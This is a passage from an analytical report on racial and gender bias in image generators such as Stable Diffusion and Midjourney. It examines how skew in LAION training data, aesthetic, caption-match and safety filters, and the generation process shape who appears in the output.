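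However, the software can produce the stereotype even when the user asks for something else, as when a charity requests a white child and receives a Black one. Alenichev told the panel that after a complex prompt finally produced a Black doctor with white children, asking Midjourney for successive versions gradually turned the doctor white and the children Black. The account doesn't include how often this happened, but together with the 2023 results it suggests that users who reject the stereotype may still have trouble avoiding it.

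The developers' choices also seem to matter. Wiegand and colleagues gave the same prompts to Meta's and Adobe's image generators and got 28% white patients from one and 87% from the other. Differences in training data could explain some of that gap, but the companies control their training data too. Aid photography can't account for the pink cancer survivors or the blindfolds, which must have come from other kinds of pictures.

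In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev and colleagues warn that correcting datasets and algorithms would be only a short-term comfort, because the abusive photographs and the history behind them would remain. They call for investment in local photojournalism. That would improve the supply of pictures slowly, and models that fail to produce a Black doctor with white patients on request need fixing in the meantime. Better software would not help much with stock images whose sellers asked the model for the stereotype.

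On this evidence, aid organisations and developers are both responsible. Aid organisations created and still publish many of the stereotyped pictures, and developers sell tools that repeat them by default and sometimes against instructions. It is not known how much of the skew in Midjourney and Google's models comes directly from the photographs, because outsiders cannot compare the models' output with their training data.

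## How imbalance in the training data predicts the output

Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION's public datasets, so outsiders can roughly compare the model's output with its training data, which they cannot do for Midjourney. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 200 million people depicted in one of these datasets. Across more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the share of women in the training images predicted the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images fairly well. There was too little data to establish the same for race.

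### How often a group appears, and with which words

Training data can be unbalanced in frequency, when a group appears rarely, or in association, when a group appears often but mostly alongside certain words. The first corresponds to a group's absence from a model's output, and the second to stereotyping.

An invented dataset with equal numbers of men and women shows why the difference matters.

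| Word in the caption | Images of men | Images of women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nurse" | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| "surgeon" | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Neither | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

A model that reproduced this dataset perfectly would draw 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons as women, even though the dataset as a whole is balanced. Adding more pictures of women would not necessarily help. Doubling their number in each occupation would raise the share of women from 10% to 18% among surgeons, but also from 90% to 95% among nurses.

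The opposite case is a dataset in which 80% of the images show men, whatever the caption. A model trained on it would generate mostly men for every job, including nursing, but it would not associate any job with men more than the others.

The strength of an association is the group's share among images with a given word, divided by its share overall:

association = P(group | word) / P(group)

For women and "nurse" in the table, the ratio is 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. In the dataset that is 80% male throughout, the ratio is 1 for every word, which means no word is associated with gender.

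Words other than job titles can also trigger an association. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested FLUX.1-dev, an open model, with prompts that specified a skin tone. When a prompt asked for pale skin and also mentioned braided hair, the skin tended to come out darker. The paper attributes this to the training images, where it says people with braids more often had dark skin. That is plausible, but the paper did not examine those images.

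Associations with gender can also persist after the data is balanced. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied software that recognises objects and actions in photographs. They balanced the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women, but the software still linked labels to gender about as strongly as before. One likely reason is that photographs of men and women differ in many unlabelled details. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2022) supports this. In COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, 69% of the training data was male. After the researchers balanced it, software could still predict gender from visual cues nearly as well. The largest change in any of their tests was a fall from 65.6 to 63.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Both studies tested recognition software, so they don't show how an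 image generator would use the remaining cues.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M consists of links to about 400 million web images, each paired with its alt text. Some links have since stopped working, and the copy that Girrbach and colleagues used, from September 2022, contained about 376 million pairs. They ran software that draws a box around each person it finds, then discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

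One person checked the boxes the software had drawn on 200 images. The boxes were correct in about 82% of the images. In 10%, the software had drawn a box around something that was not human, and in the rest it had missed someone. It found people about equally well regardless of their gender, ethnicity or skin tone.

To label gender, the team had three vision-language models examine 3 million boxes, then selected 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the models agreed on. The team used most of these to train a smaller classifier that could process the whole dataset, labelling each box as male, female, mixed (for boxes containing both) or unclear. The classifier was 97% accurate on held-out examples, but these were probably easier than average because other models had already agreed on them. On two datasets with human labels, it was 95% and 90% accurate.

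Race was harder to classify. For each of seven racial or ethnic categories, the team collected a million boxes from images whose captions contained related words, mostly names of countries. They kept a box as a possible training example only if all three models assigned it to the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 34% of the "Black" boxes but fewer than 3% of the "Latino" ones. The classifier therefore learned from people whom the models all placed in the expected category, and it may miss people who look less typical of their category.

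Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. They never disagreed with the classifier about whether someone was a man or a woman, though they sometimes chose "unclear" or "mixed" where it had chosen a gender. On race, the average kappa was 0.64 between the humans and the classifier, and only 0.65 between the two humans. The classifier's race labels are about as consistent as human ones, but neither are very consistent, so they are more useful for comparing large groups of images than for counting a small category exactly.

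### Who appears in the dataset

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women; the rest were mixed or unclear. Among the people with a clear gender, about 55% were men. This imbalance is small compared with those in generated images. In the audit of everyday activities and jobs described earlier, nearly all the nurses were women and nearly all the construction workers were men. Those models learned from other data, but if their training sets had a similar overall mix and the models reproduced only that mix, about 45% of the people in each job would be women.

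About 28% of the boxes were labelled as showing white people, roughly four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes had no clear race label, so white people made up more than half of those that did. Their true share may be higher, because in tests the classifier marked white people as "unclear" more often than people from other groups. There is weaker evidence that it also did this to some Black people.

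The imbalance is also geographical. The United States and India each had about 600,000 images that named the country and showed a person, more than any other country. But India has about four times as many people as the United States, so it appeared about a quarter as often relative to its population. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia were also under-represented for their populations.

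CC12M, a smaller web dataset of 12 million image-text pairs, had a similar mix but with more white people. This suggests that the pattern comes from the web, or from how researchers usually collect images, and is not specific to LAION-400M.

### Crime, sentiment and poverty

To look for harmful associations, Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "terrorist". They compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. A change of +100% means the first share is double the second, which is an association of 2 on the scale above.

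| Group | Change in share among crime-related images |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The share of Middle Eastern people roughly tripled. These are relative changes, however, and white people started from such a large share that they were probably still the largest group in the crime-related images. A model that copied these proportions would draw many white criminals, but in the tests described earlier, Stable Diffusion XL never drew a white person as "a terrorist". The pooled figures for all 63 words cannot explain such an extreme result, although the images for "terrorist" alone may be much more skewed.

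A crime word in a caption may not describe the person in the picture, who could be a police officer, a victim or a lawyer. Some of the words also have innocent meanings, such as "battery", which is on the list as a form of assault but on the web more often refers to a power source. A model can still learn the association because it trains on the same captions, but the figures do not measure how often web captions describe someone as a criminal.

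The tone of the captions differed in a similar way. A program that scores text by its positive and negative words classified 40% of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any racial group. The share was 33% for men and 21% for women. Yet captions for women scored higher on a hate-speech detector, and many of the highest-scoring ones were for sexual content. The detector's developers trained it partly to find hatred of women, which may explain some of the difference, but a caption can also demean a woman while using pleasant words.

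The team also looked for associations without choosing the words in advance. A vision-language model wrote a description of each of the 200 million people, and another model turned each description into a list of numbers. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break such lists down into a small number of recurring features, and matched the features to 2,392 topics. For each combination of gender and race, they ranked the topics by pointwise mutual information:

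PMI = log [P(group, topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

This score is the logarithm of the association measure above, so 0 means no association and a positive score means the group and topic appear together more often than they would by chance. The table lists some of the highest-ranked topics.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, assault, population growth | Poverty and hunger, gymnastics, skin conditions |
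| East Asian | Comics, video games, martial arts | Comics, school, dolls |
| Latino | Bullfighting, luxury cars, soccer | Culture, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, the military | Islam, archaeology, data protection |
| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Hinduism, folk music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour issues | Markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
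| White | Ice hockey, ageing, management | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Many of these topics are regional and unsurprising, especially since the team used country names to find training examples for the race classifier. The link between Black women and poverty matters more here because it could lead a model to draw African people as poor. "Poverty and hunger" ranked sixth for Black women and "poverty" twelfth, and neither was in the top 20 for any other group.

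But "curling" and "volcanic eruption" ranked above both, and neither makes obvious sense, so the method is noisy. PMI also measures how distinctive a topic is, not how common, so poverty could be a leading topic for Black women even if very few pictures of them show it. And because the topics come from descriptions written by a model rather than the original captions, that model may have introduced some of the associations. The finding is a reason to examine the pictures of poverty in LAION directly, but it does not yet explain the aid images that Midjourney produced.

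### Comparing the dataset with generated images

Girrbach and colleagues next tested whether associations in the data predict those in the output. They began with 3,710 words that describe people, including jobs, social roles and adjectives. For each word, they found the LAION-400M captions that contained it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They used only words that occurred at least 100 times, which left 2,261 from one published list and 356 from another.

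They then generated images with two early versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.1 and 1.4, using prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They aimed for 100 usable images per word from each model, or 742,000 in all. An image counted as usable if software found exactly one person in it and could label that person as male or female.

This gives two percentages for every word, one from the data and one from the model. The researchers plotted each pair as a point, drew the best straight line through the points, and calculated R², the proportion of the variation in the model's percentages that the line accounts for:

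R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the share of women in the model's images for a word, ŷ is the share the line predicts, and ȳ is the average over all words. An R² of 0 means the line predicts no better than the average, and an R² of 1 means every point lies on the line. R² was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

The team ran a similar test on versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M itself. CLIP does not generate images, so the test measured whether it places a word closer to pictures of women or to pictures of men:

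d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

R² was 0.71 for pictures from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 for pictures from two other collections. The first figure may be inflated, because the models had probably seen many of those pictures during training. Twelve versions of CLIP gave similar results.

These relationships are strong given that the line's only predictor is how often a word appears with pictures of women. It leaves out the rest of the caption, the order of training and the design of the model.

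### What the test does not show

The paper summarises its result as the training data predicting 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is easy to misread because R² measures how closely the model matches the data in ranking and spacing the words, not how large the skew is. The invented models below all have an R² of exactly 1.

| Share of women in the data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
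| 20% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 40% | 95% |

Model A copies the gender proportions in the data, Model B draws half as many women as the data contain for every word, and Model C exaggerates every skew in the data. An R² of 0.64 therefore does not mean that the data cause 64% of the skew in pictures of sailors and the model causes the other 36%.

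Stable Diffusion's output was skewed toward men compared with its training data. Many words whose training images mostly showed women still produced mostly images of men. The relationship between the two also seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, with the model's percentages closer to 0 or 100 than the data's, as would happen if generation amplified bias. But fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

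Predictions for single words can also be far off. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 60% of the standard deviation of the model's percentages. If that standard deviation were 30 points, the line would typically miss by 18. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations. A word that rarely appears with pictures of women might still take on a female association from other words that often appear beside it. Some may also come from labelling errors and words with several meanings. The test cannot separate these from effects of the model itself.

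The correlation between the dataset and CLIP was weakest for some of the most sensitive words. It was low, though still positive, across 59 crime words and 42 personality traits. Nearly all the crime words leaned male in both the dataset and CLIP, but the words that leaned furthest differed. When almost every word leans the same way, a linear fit has less variation to explain.

A correlation also does not establish a cause. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger and later collection, and developers had selected some of that data for visual appeal. LAION-400M is a stand-in for their real training set. Both collections come from the web, and almost any large sample of the web would probably contain more women than men for "nurse". The versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M itself avoid this problem, so they are a better test of transfer, although they do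 not generate images. Early versions of Stable Diffusion also used OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts. *Data Matters Most* notes that OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million private image–text pairs, so some of Stable Diffusion's associations may come from data that nobody outside OpenAI can count.

The clearest way to establish a cause is to change the data and train again. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, on sets of images with different racial mixes, and the mix in the output matched the mix in the training set. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) describes a similar test, in which copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were trained on different mixes of skin tones and their output varied accordingly. These experiments are good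 evidence that how often a group appears in the training data affects the output. But they did not vary the words paired with each group, so they do not test whether a caption such as "poor" or "criminal" passes on a racial association.

That gap matters because the race part of the LAION-400M study was inconclusive. Too few images combined a given word with a person who was not white. The study therefore shows that crime words and Middle Eastern people appear together unusually often in the data, but it does not show that this makes Stable Diffusion draw criminals as Middle Eastern.

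More training data does not necessarily reduce bias. *Data Matters Most* compares CLIP with OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION. A larger image encoder reduced gender skew in CLIP but increased both gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP. Enlarging the LAION training set from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs increased skew further. The effect of scale therefore seems to depend on where the data come from.

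### Whether scarcity is enough to explain the pattern

*BiasIG* tries to distinguish the two kinds of imbalance from the output alone. It calls a model's bias "ignorance" if the model favours the same group whether the prompt is flattering or unflattering, and "discrimination" if it favours one group for flattering prompts and another for unflattering ones. One would expect ignorance if a group were simply rare in the training data, whereas discrimination suggests that the model has learned to associate groups with good or bad qualities.

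The test uses pairs of prompts such as "rich" and "poor". For each group, let p be its share of the images for the flattering prompt and q its share for the unflattering one, and let p′ and q′ be the corresponding shares in population statistics. The size of the deviation is:

α = k × [(p − p′)² + (q − q′)²]

where k is a weight. The score, called the manifestation factor, starts at 0.5. If the group is over-represented for one prompt and under-represented for the other, the test adds α. If it is over-represented for both or under-represented for both, the test subtracts α. A score near 0 indicates ignorance and a score near 1 discrimination.

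*BiasIG* tested eight open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Σ. All scored between 0.63 and 0.66, on the discrimination side of its scale. The paper argues that scarcity in the training data cannot alone explain this, because a shortage of Black people should make them rare in images for every prompt. It reports that the models instead favoured white people for flattering prompts and marginalised groups for unflattering ones.

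The basic logic is sound. If a group's share of the data were the same for every word, a model that copied the data would draw the group equally often for every prompt, so a share that changes with the prompt needs another explanation. But the score does not separate the two kinds of bias cleanly, because it depends on the population figures. For example, a model might draw white people for 80% of "rich" prompts and 50% of "poor" ones.

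| White share of the reference population | "Rich" images | "Poor" images | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Too many white people | Too few white people | Discrimination |
| 20% | Too many white people | Too many white people | Ignorance |

The images are the same in both rows, and in both the model associates whiteness with wealth. *BiasIG* uses world population figures for race, in which the white share is low, so it would tend to classify such a model as ignorant. That should make it harder for the test to find racial discrimination. But the overall score also averages in sex and age, so a value of 0.64 does not by itself show that the pattern holds for race.

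*BiasIG* bases a second argument on PixArt-Σ, which it says learned from a much smaller dataset than the other models and did worse on general diversity, yet had a similar manifestation factor of 0.65. The paper concludes that discrimination comes from the associations in the data, not the amount of data. This comparison is weak because a small dataset can contain the same proportion of Black people as a large one, which makes size a poor measure of how scarce a group is. In addition, the source the paper cites for the dataset's size describes an earlier model, PixArt-α.

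Training data can also have too few images of a particular combination of traits. *BiasIG* found that the models failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could usually draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Both prompts need one white person and one East Asian person, so a shortage of either group cannot explain the difference, but a shortage of photographs of East Asian husbands with white wives could. In another test, women made up 51% of the tennis players drawn by a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, but only 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian player. The paper attributes this to a probable lack of South Asian sportswomen in the data. Such a shortage amounts to an association between South Asian athletes and men.

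*BIGbench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of *BiasIG*, reported the same scores and concluded that the bias came from insufficient ethical oversight during data collection, perhaps because collectors had unconscious stereotypes. *BiasIG* says more cautiously that the training data contain stereotypes. Neither paper examined any training data, and software collects most web datasets automatically, so the collectors' attitudes are hard to infer from the generated images.

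The counts from LAION-400M supply some of the missing evidence. Black and Middle Eastern people were more common in images with crime words than in the dataset as a whole, and white people were less common. *BiasIG* infers this kind of association from outputs, although it has no Middle Eastern category and used different words. Researchers have therefore measured skewed racial associations in both the data and the output, but they have not yet shown, word by word, that the associations in the data predict those in the output.

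### Models with undisclosed data

None of these tests can currently determine where the skew in the leading commercial models comes from, because the developers do not disclose their training sets. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also may not apply to models trained on machine-written captions instead of alt text.

A company could make the comparison without releasing its images by publishing only the share of each group for each word, in the data and in the output. Girrbach and colleagues mention one team that labelled gender and profession for a billion image–text pairs in WebLI, a private Google dataset, but did not release the labels. A company can therefore label data at this scale, and a small change in what developers publish would let outsiders test their models as they can now test Stable Diffusion.

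## How filtering changes who is in the training data

Before training an image model, developers use automatic rules to discard most of the pictures they collected from the web. LAION-5B, the source of early Stable Diffusion's training data, kept 5.86 billion of about 50 billion image–text pairs. A rule meant to remove low-quality pictures therefore also affects who appears in the training data. LAION-400M was filtered in a similar way, so the counts in the previous section cover only people in the pictures that were kept.

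Researchers have measured how often pictures of different groups pass filters for visual appeal, image-caption match, and safety. These filters do not all shift the balance between groups in the same direction.

### Visual appeal

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores images from 1 to 10. LAION used it to select about 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. About 625,000 of those images scored at least 6.5, and researchers often use this smaller set to refine a model.

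The predictor learned from human ratings. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of those ratings in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*.

| Source of ratings | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 competition photographs | Users of an English-language photography site, 2002–2012 | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
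| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

Fifty people supplied 87% of the ratings in the second set. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and said in a video that he weighted the three sets equally because of his "subjective taste". The photography site's users judged each picture against a competition theme, so their votes were not meant to rank a portrait against a landscape.

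To find out who appears in images that pass the 6.5 cut, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that name groups. They scored each word by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithmic measure used in the LAION-400M study to link groups with topics. Here a positive score means that images with the word in their captions pass more often than average.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest score of all the words tested. Images passed less often than average if their captions mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people, and more often if they mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians.

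Words with the same PMI can appear in very different numbers of captions. "White" and "Latino" both scored −0.95, which means that images captioned with either word passed the filter at roughly 40% or 50% of the average rate, depending on the base of the logarithm. But 9,617 images in the top set had "white" in the caption, and only 26 had a form of "Latino". "Woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 captions, "gay" in 102, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

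The audit compares images that scored above 6.5 with others that scored at least 4.5, so it doesn't show which people the 4.5 cutoff removed. That cutoff affected far more of Stable Diffusion's training data.

A higher pass rate does not necessarily help women, because the filter may be selecting them for their looks. Suppose it keeps 3% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men, and nearly all the women in the pictures it keeps are young and posing for a portrait. Women's share of the data rises, but a smaller proportion of those women are older or shown at work. Taylor and colleagues connect the result to the "male gaze", the idea that Western art presents women for the pleasure of a male viewer.

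That reading is plausible, but the audit did not record the age, clothing or pose of the women whose images passed. It also found that, in a collection of 81,444 artworks, about 5% of portraits scored at least 6.5, compared with only 3 of 1,923 nudes. This result fits a preference for conventional portraits better than a simple preference for sexualised pictures.

The predictor also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none of those came from the department for Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas, which had 6,191 images. At the average rate for the collection, the department would have had only four or five. The result is stronger at a score of 6, which about 80 of the department's images would have reached at the average rate, but none did.

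Much of this gap may come from the type of object rather than its origin. None of the 30,011 Greek and Roman images reached 6.5 either, and only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative arts did. The predictor scores realistic, flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, and 60 of the 177 top images were Japanese woodblock prints. A developer who applied the 6.5 cutoff would lose all the African and Oceanian art, whatever the reason for its low scores.

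### Match between image and caption

The strictest of the three filters uses CLIP to check whether a caption fits its picture. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million image–text pairs from DataComp, a public project for comparing ways to build datasets. They kept pairs with a CLIP similarity score of at least 0.243, the top 30%. DataComp's developers had chosen that cutoff because models trained on the resulting data did well on tests such as recognising objects.

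Hong and colleagues ran face-analysis software on a sample and found about 11,000 images with exactly one face. There were 42.1% more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. Images of men passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher than images of women, a difference too large to be chance in a sample of this size. Under a second labelling method, 25% of images of women and 28% of images of men passed.

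Among people who appeared to be under 20, girls and young women were more common than boys and young men and passed the filter more often. Among older people, the same was true of men. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce.

The results for race do not fit that description. Faces labeled White made up 67% of the total before filtering, but they passed the filter less often than faces labeled Latino or Black. Faces labeled Asian had the lowest pass rate. The pass rate was 35% for Black men and 29% for Black women. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) notes that captions mention dark skin more often than light skin. This may be why Black faces passed more often than White faces, because a caption that mentions something visible should match its picture better.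 The race labels are rough because they came from CLIP's classification of the faces.

Of the captions that contained "woman" or "women", 61% passed, about twice the average for all pairs, even though pictures of women passed less often than pictures of men. Captions with these words are usually in English and describe a person, both of which probably help them pass. A picture of a woman captioned only "surgeon", or captioned in Thai, doesn't have this advantage.

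The filter also strengthened some associations between words and gender. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they also had a word for men, and those with "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they also had a word for women. The remaining training data would therefore pair "career" with men more often than the web does. The filter was much more likely to discard captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people than captions with other identity words.

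Language had a larger effect than gender. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, English must have risen to about 57% of the captions that remained, and only about 20% of captions in other languages must have passed. CLIP had learned from English captions, so it had little basis for scoring captions in other languages. Websites with country domains from outside the West also tended to have low pass rates, and some of this gap remained among English text alone.

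Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. This may affect which images of vulnerable people stay in the training data, because stock sites sell staged scenes with literal captions, including the poverty images described earlier. If older stock pictures of patients and aid recipients followed the same conventions, the filter would be more likely to keep them than family snapshots with vague captions. This is a guess, because Hong and colleagues did not count pictures of poor, ill or disabled people.

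The audit shows what the filter removed, but it does not show that CLIP responded to gender or race itself. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, and even an unbiased filter would then keep more of their pictures. The data would become less balanced, and a fairer version of CLIP might not fix that.

### Safety

The best evidence that a filter changes a model's output comes from an experiment OpenAI described in 2022 in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. OpenAI says it trained software to find violent and sexual images and set it to catch nearly all of them, even if it wrongly flagged many others. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

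OpenAI then trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced mostly images of men, and the second produced images of men almost exclusively. Because only the data differed, this is evidence that filtering caused the increase in images of men, although OpenAI did not publish the number of images.

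A count of caption words confirmed that the filter had affected women more than men, with "woman" becoming 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. The company suggested this might be because the original dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often, or because the software flagged harmless pictures of women.

These reductions seem too small to explain the change in the CEO images. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined total afterward. The filter may have removed a larger share of the pictures relevant to "a ceo", or the model may have amplified a modest change in its data.

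OpenAI responded by giving more weight to the kinds of picture that the filter had made scarce. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Counting each remaining dog picture twice during training restores the balance. For the real data, another classifier estimated whether an image was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered set, and its estimate became a weight:

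weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gave an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, that image counted four times (0.8/0.2). OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of identifying the broad types of picture that had become rarer.

After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and the model's output moved much closer to that of the unfiltered model. This met OpenAI's goal of undoing the filter's effect. But the unfiltered model also drew mostly male CEOs, and reweighting did not correct that skew. It also could not restore the variety lost with the deleted pictures, because it only repeats the ones that remain.

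There is other evidence that safety software wrongly flags women. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) detectors on ordinary photographs, and all three flagged women more often than men. The detector that LAION supplied with LAION-5B was the worst. It flagged 18.5% of the women and 0.7% of the men in one collection, and 5.1% and 0.8% in another. Filtering the first collection with it would have reduced women's share from 36% to 32%. The detector seemed to react to women's faces. In one picture it focused on a woman's face although a man beside her had much more exposed skin.

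Stability AI used LAION's detector to filter the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (Stability AI, 2022) reports that the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people" in the data, and that the company loosened it for version 2.1 after users complained. Microsoft's model card for that version, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, lists a threshold of 0.1 on the detector's scale from 0 to 1. Leu and colleagues flagged only images scoring above 0.7, so a threshold of 0.1 would have removed an even larger number of harmless pictures.

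If the filter removed mostly pictures of women, it could help explain why Luccioni and colleagues found a stronger gender skew in Stable Diffusion 2 than in version 1.4. But Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that processes prompts, so the filter is only one possible explanation.

Safety software can also screen finished images. Garcia and colleagues used 4,614 web captions as prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran its built-in safety checker on the results. Women appeared in 35% of the pictures the captions came from but accounted for 51.6% of the generated images that the checker flagged. Either the model made more sexual images from captions about women, or the checker was more likely to flag images of women.

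The checker flagged only 36 images. The 51.6% figure corresponds to 16 out of 31, presumably the images with a clear gender label. With a sampling margin of about 18 percentage points, the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Leu and colleagues tested what appears to be the same checker on real photographs from the same collection, and it wrongly flagged 5.5% of women and 4.1% of men. That difference alone would raise women's share of the flagged images from 35% to about 42%. If the rest of the gap is real, the model probably contributed to it too.

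### Where the filters pull in different directions

The caption-match and safety filters tend to remove pictures of women more often than pictures of men, while the aesthetic filter tends to do the opposite. Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 pictures of each sex, and the pass rates from the audits apply one after another. The caption-match filter, CLIP, leaves 250 pictures of women and 280 of men. LAION's safety detector, at its worst, then leaves about 204 of women and 278 of men. An aesthetic filter would restore an even split if it kept pictures of women about a third more often than pictures of men.

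Counting people by gender in that dataset would show no bias, but the women in it would be those whose captions matched well, whose faces did not trigger the safety detector and whose pictures the predictor rated as attractive. This calculation does not account for how real filters overlap, and no audit has tracked the same images through all three.

The filters also have conflicting effects on which skin tones remain in the data. The safety detectors wrongly flagged light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, and in DataComp the CLIP filter kept Black people at the highest rate, so neither explains why image models draw so many white people. But the aesthetic and caption-match filters both lower the pass rate for captions that mention LGBTQ+ people, and no audited filter is known to offset this.

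### Filters in current models

Most of these findings concern filters from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since changed both the tools and the thresholds. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that the company relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. People in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. The new filters may have contributed to the shift towards women, but OpenAI had also changed other parts of the model.

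The same three kinds of filter are still in use. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a strict safety threshold of 0.1 and an aesthetic threshold that rises from 4.5 to 6.5 during training, though its aesthetic predictor uses a different scale from LAION's. In *JoyAI-Image* (2026), a technical-quality filter keeps about 34% of images at one stage and 20% at the next. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also combines a safety detector with an aesthetic model, but its filtering is meant to preserve a range of styles.

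Some developers have replaced the scoring tools. *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses its own aesthetic model, trained on choices that people or other models made between pairs of pictures. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using Chinese CLIP and a newer model, SigLIP 2, to match captions to images, which could reduce the advantage of English. But *BlendFusion* (2026) still uses the older CLIPScore and LAION aesthetic predictor to select synthetic training images.

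*MONET* (2026), an open dataset that includes LAION images, deletes an image if any of three safety detectors flags it. This catches more harmful images than a single detector would, but it also removes every harmless image that any of the three flags by mistake. The filtering removed only about 1% of the pool, so it cannot have changed the overall balance of men and women much, though it could have shrunk a small category such as women in swimwear.

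Published thresholds like these do not show whose images were removed, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess from older audits. In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) tested newer moderation tools, based on vision-language models, on the photographs that Garcia and colleagues had labelled. Two of the models removed more pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women.

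## How generation can strengthen or weaken the skew in the data

A model learns from the images that remain after filtering. Researchers disagree about how often its output amplifies the skew in those images, largely because they compare the output with different sets of training images. Generation settings can also change who appears in the output without changing the trained model.

### Whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates its data

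In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images of 62 occupations with their share in its training data. For each occupation, they sampled 500 LAION-5B images whose captions named the job. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts and used CLIP to label gender. On a sample of 200 images, CLIP agreed with the majority of seven human raters 98% of the time.

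The table gives the share of women for some of the occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Occupation | Training images | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" | "Smiling" | "At work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Engineer | 21% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Attorney | 29% | 43% | 9% | 43% | 65% |
| Surgeon | 30% | 83% | 16% | 68% | 83% |
| Supervisor | 65% | 18% | 5% | 17% | 15% |
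| Nurse | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

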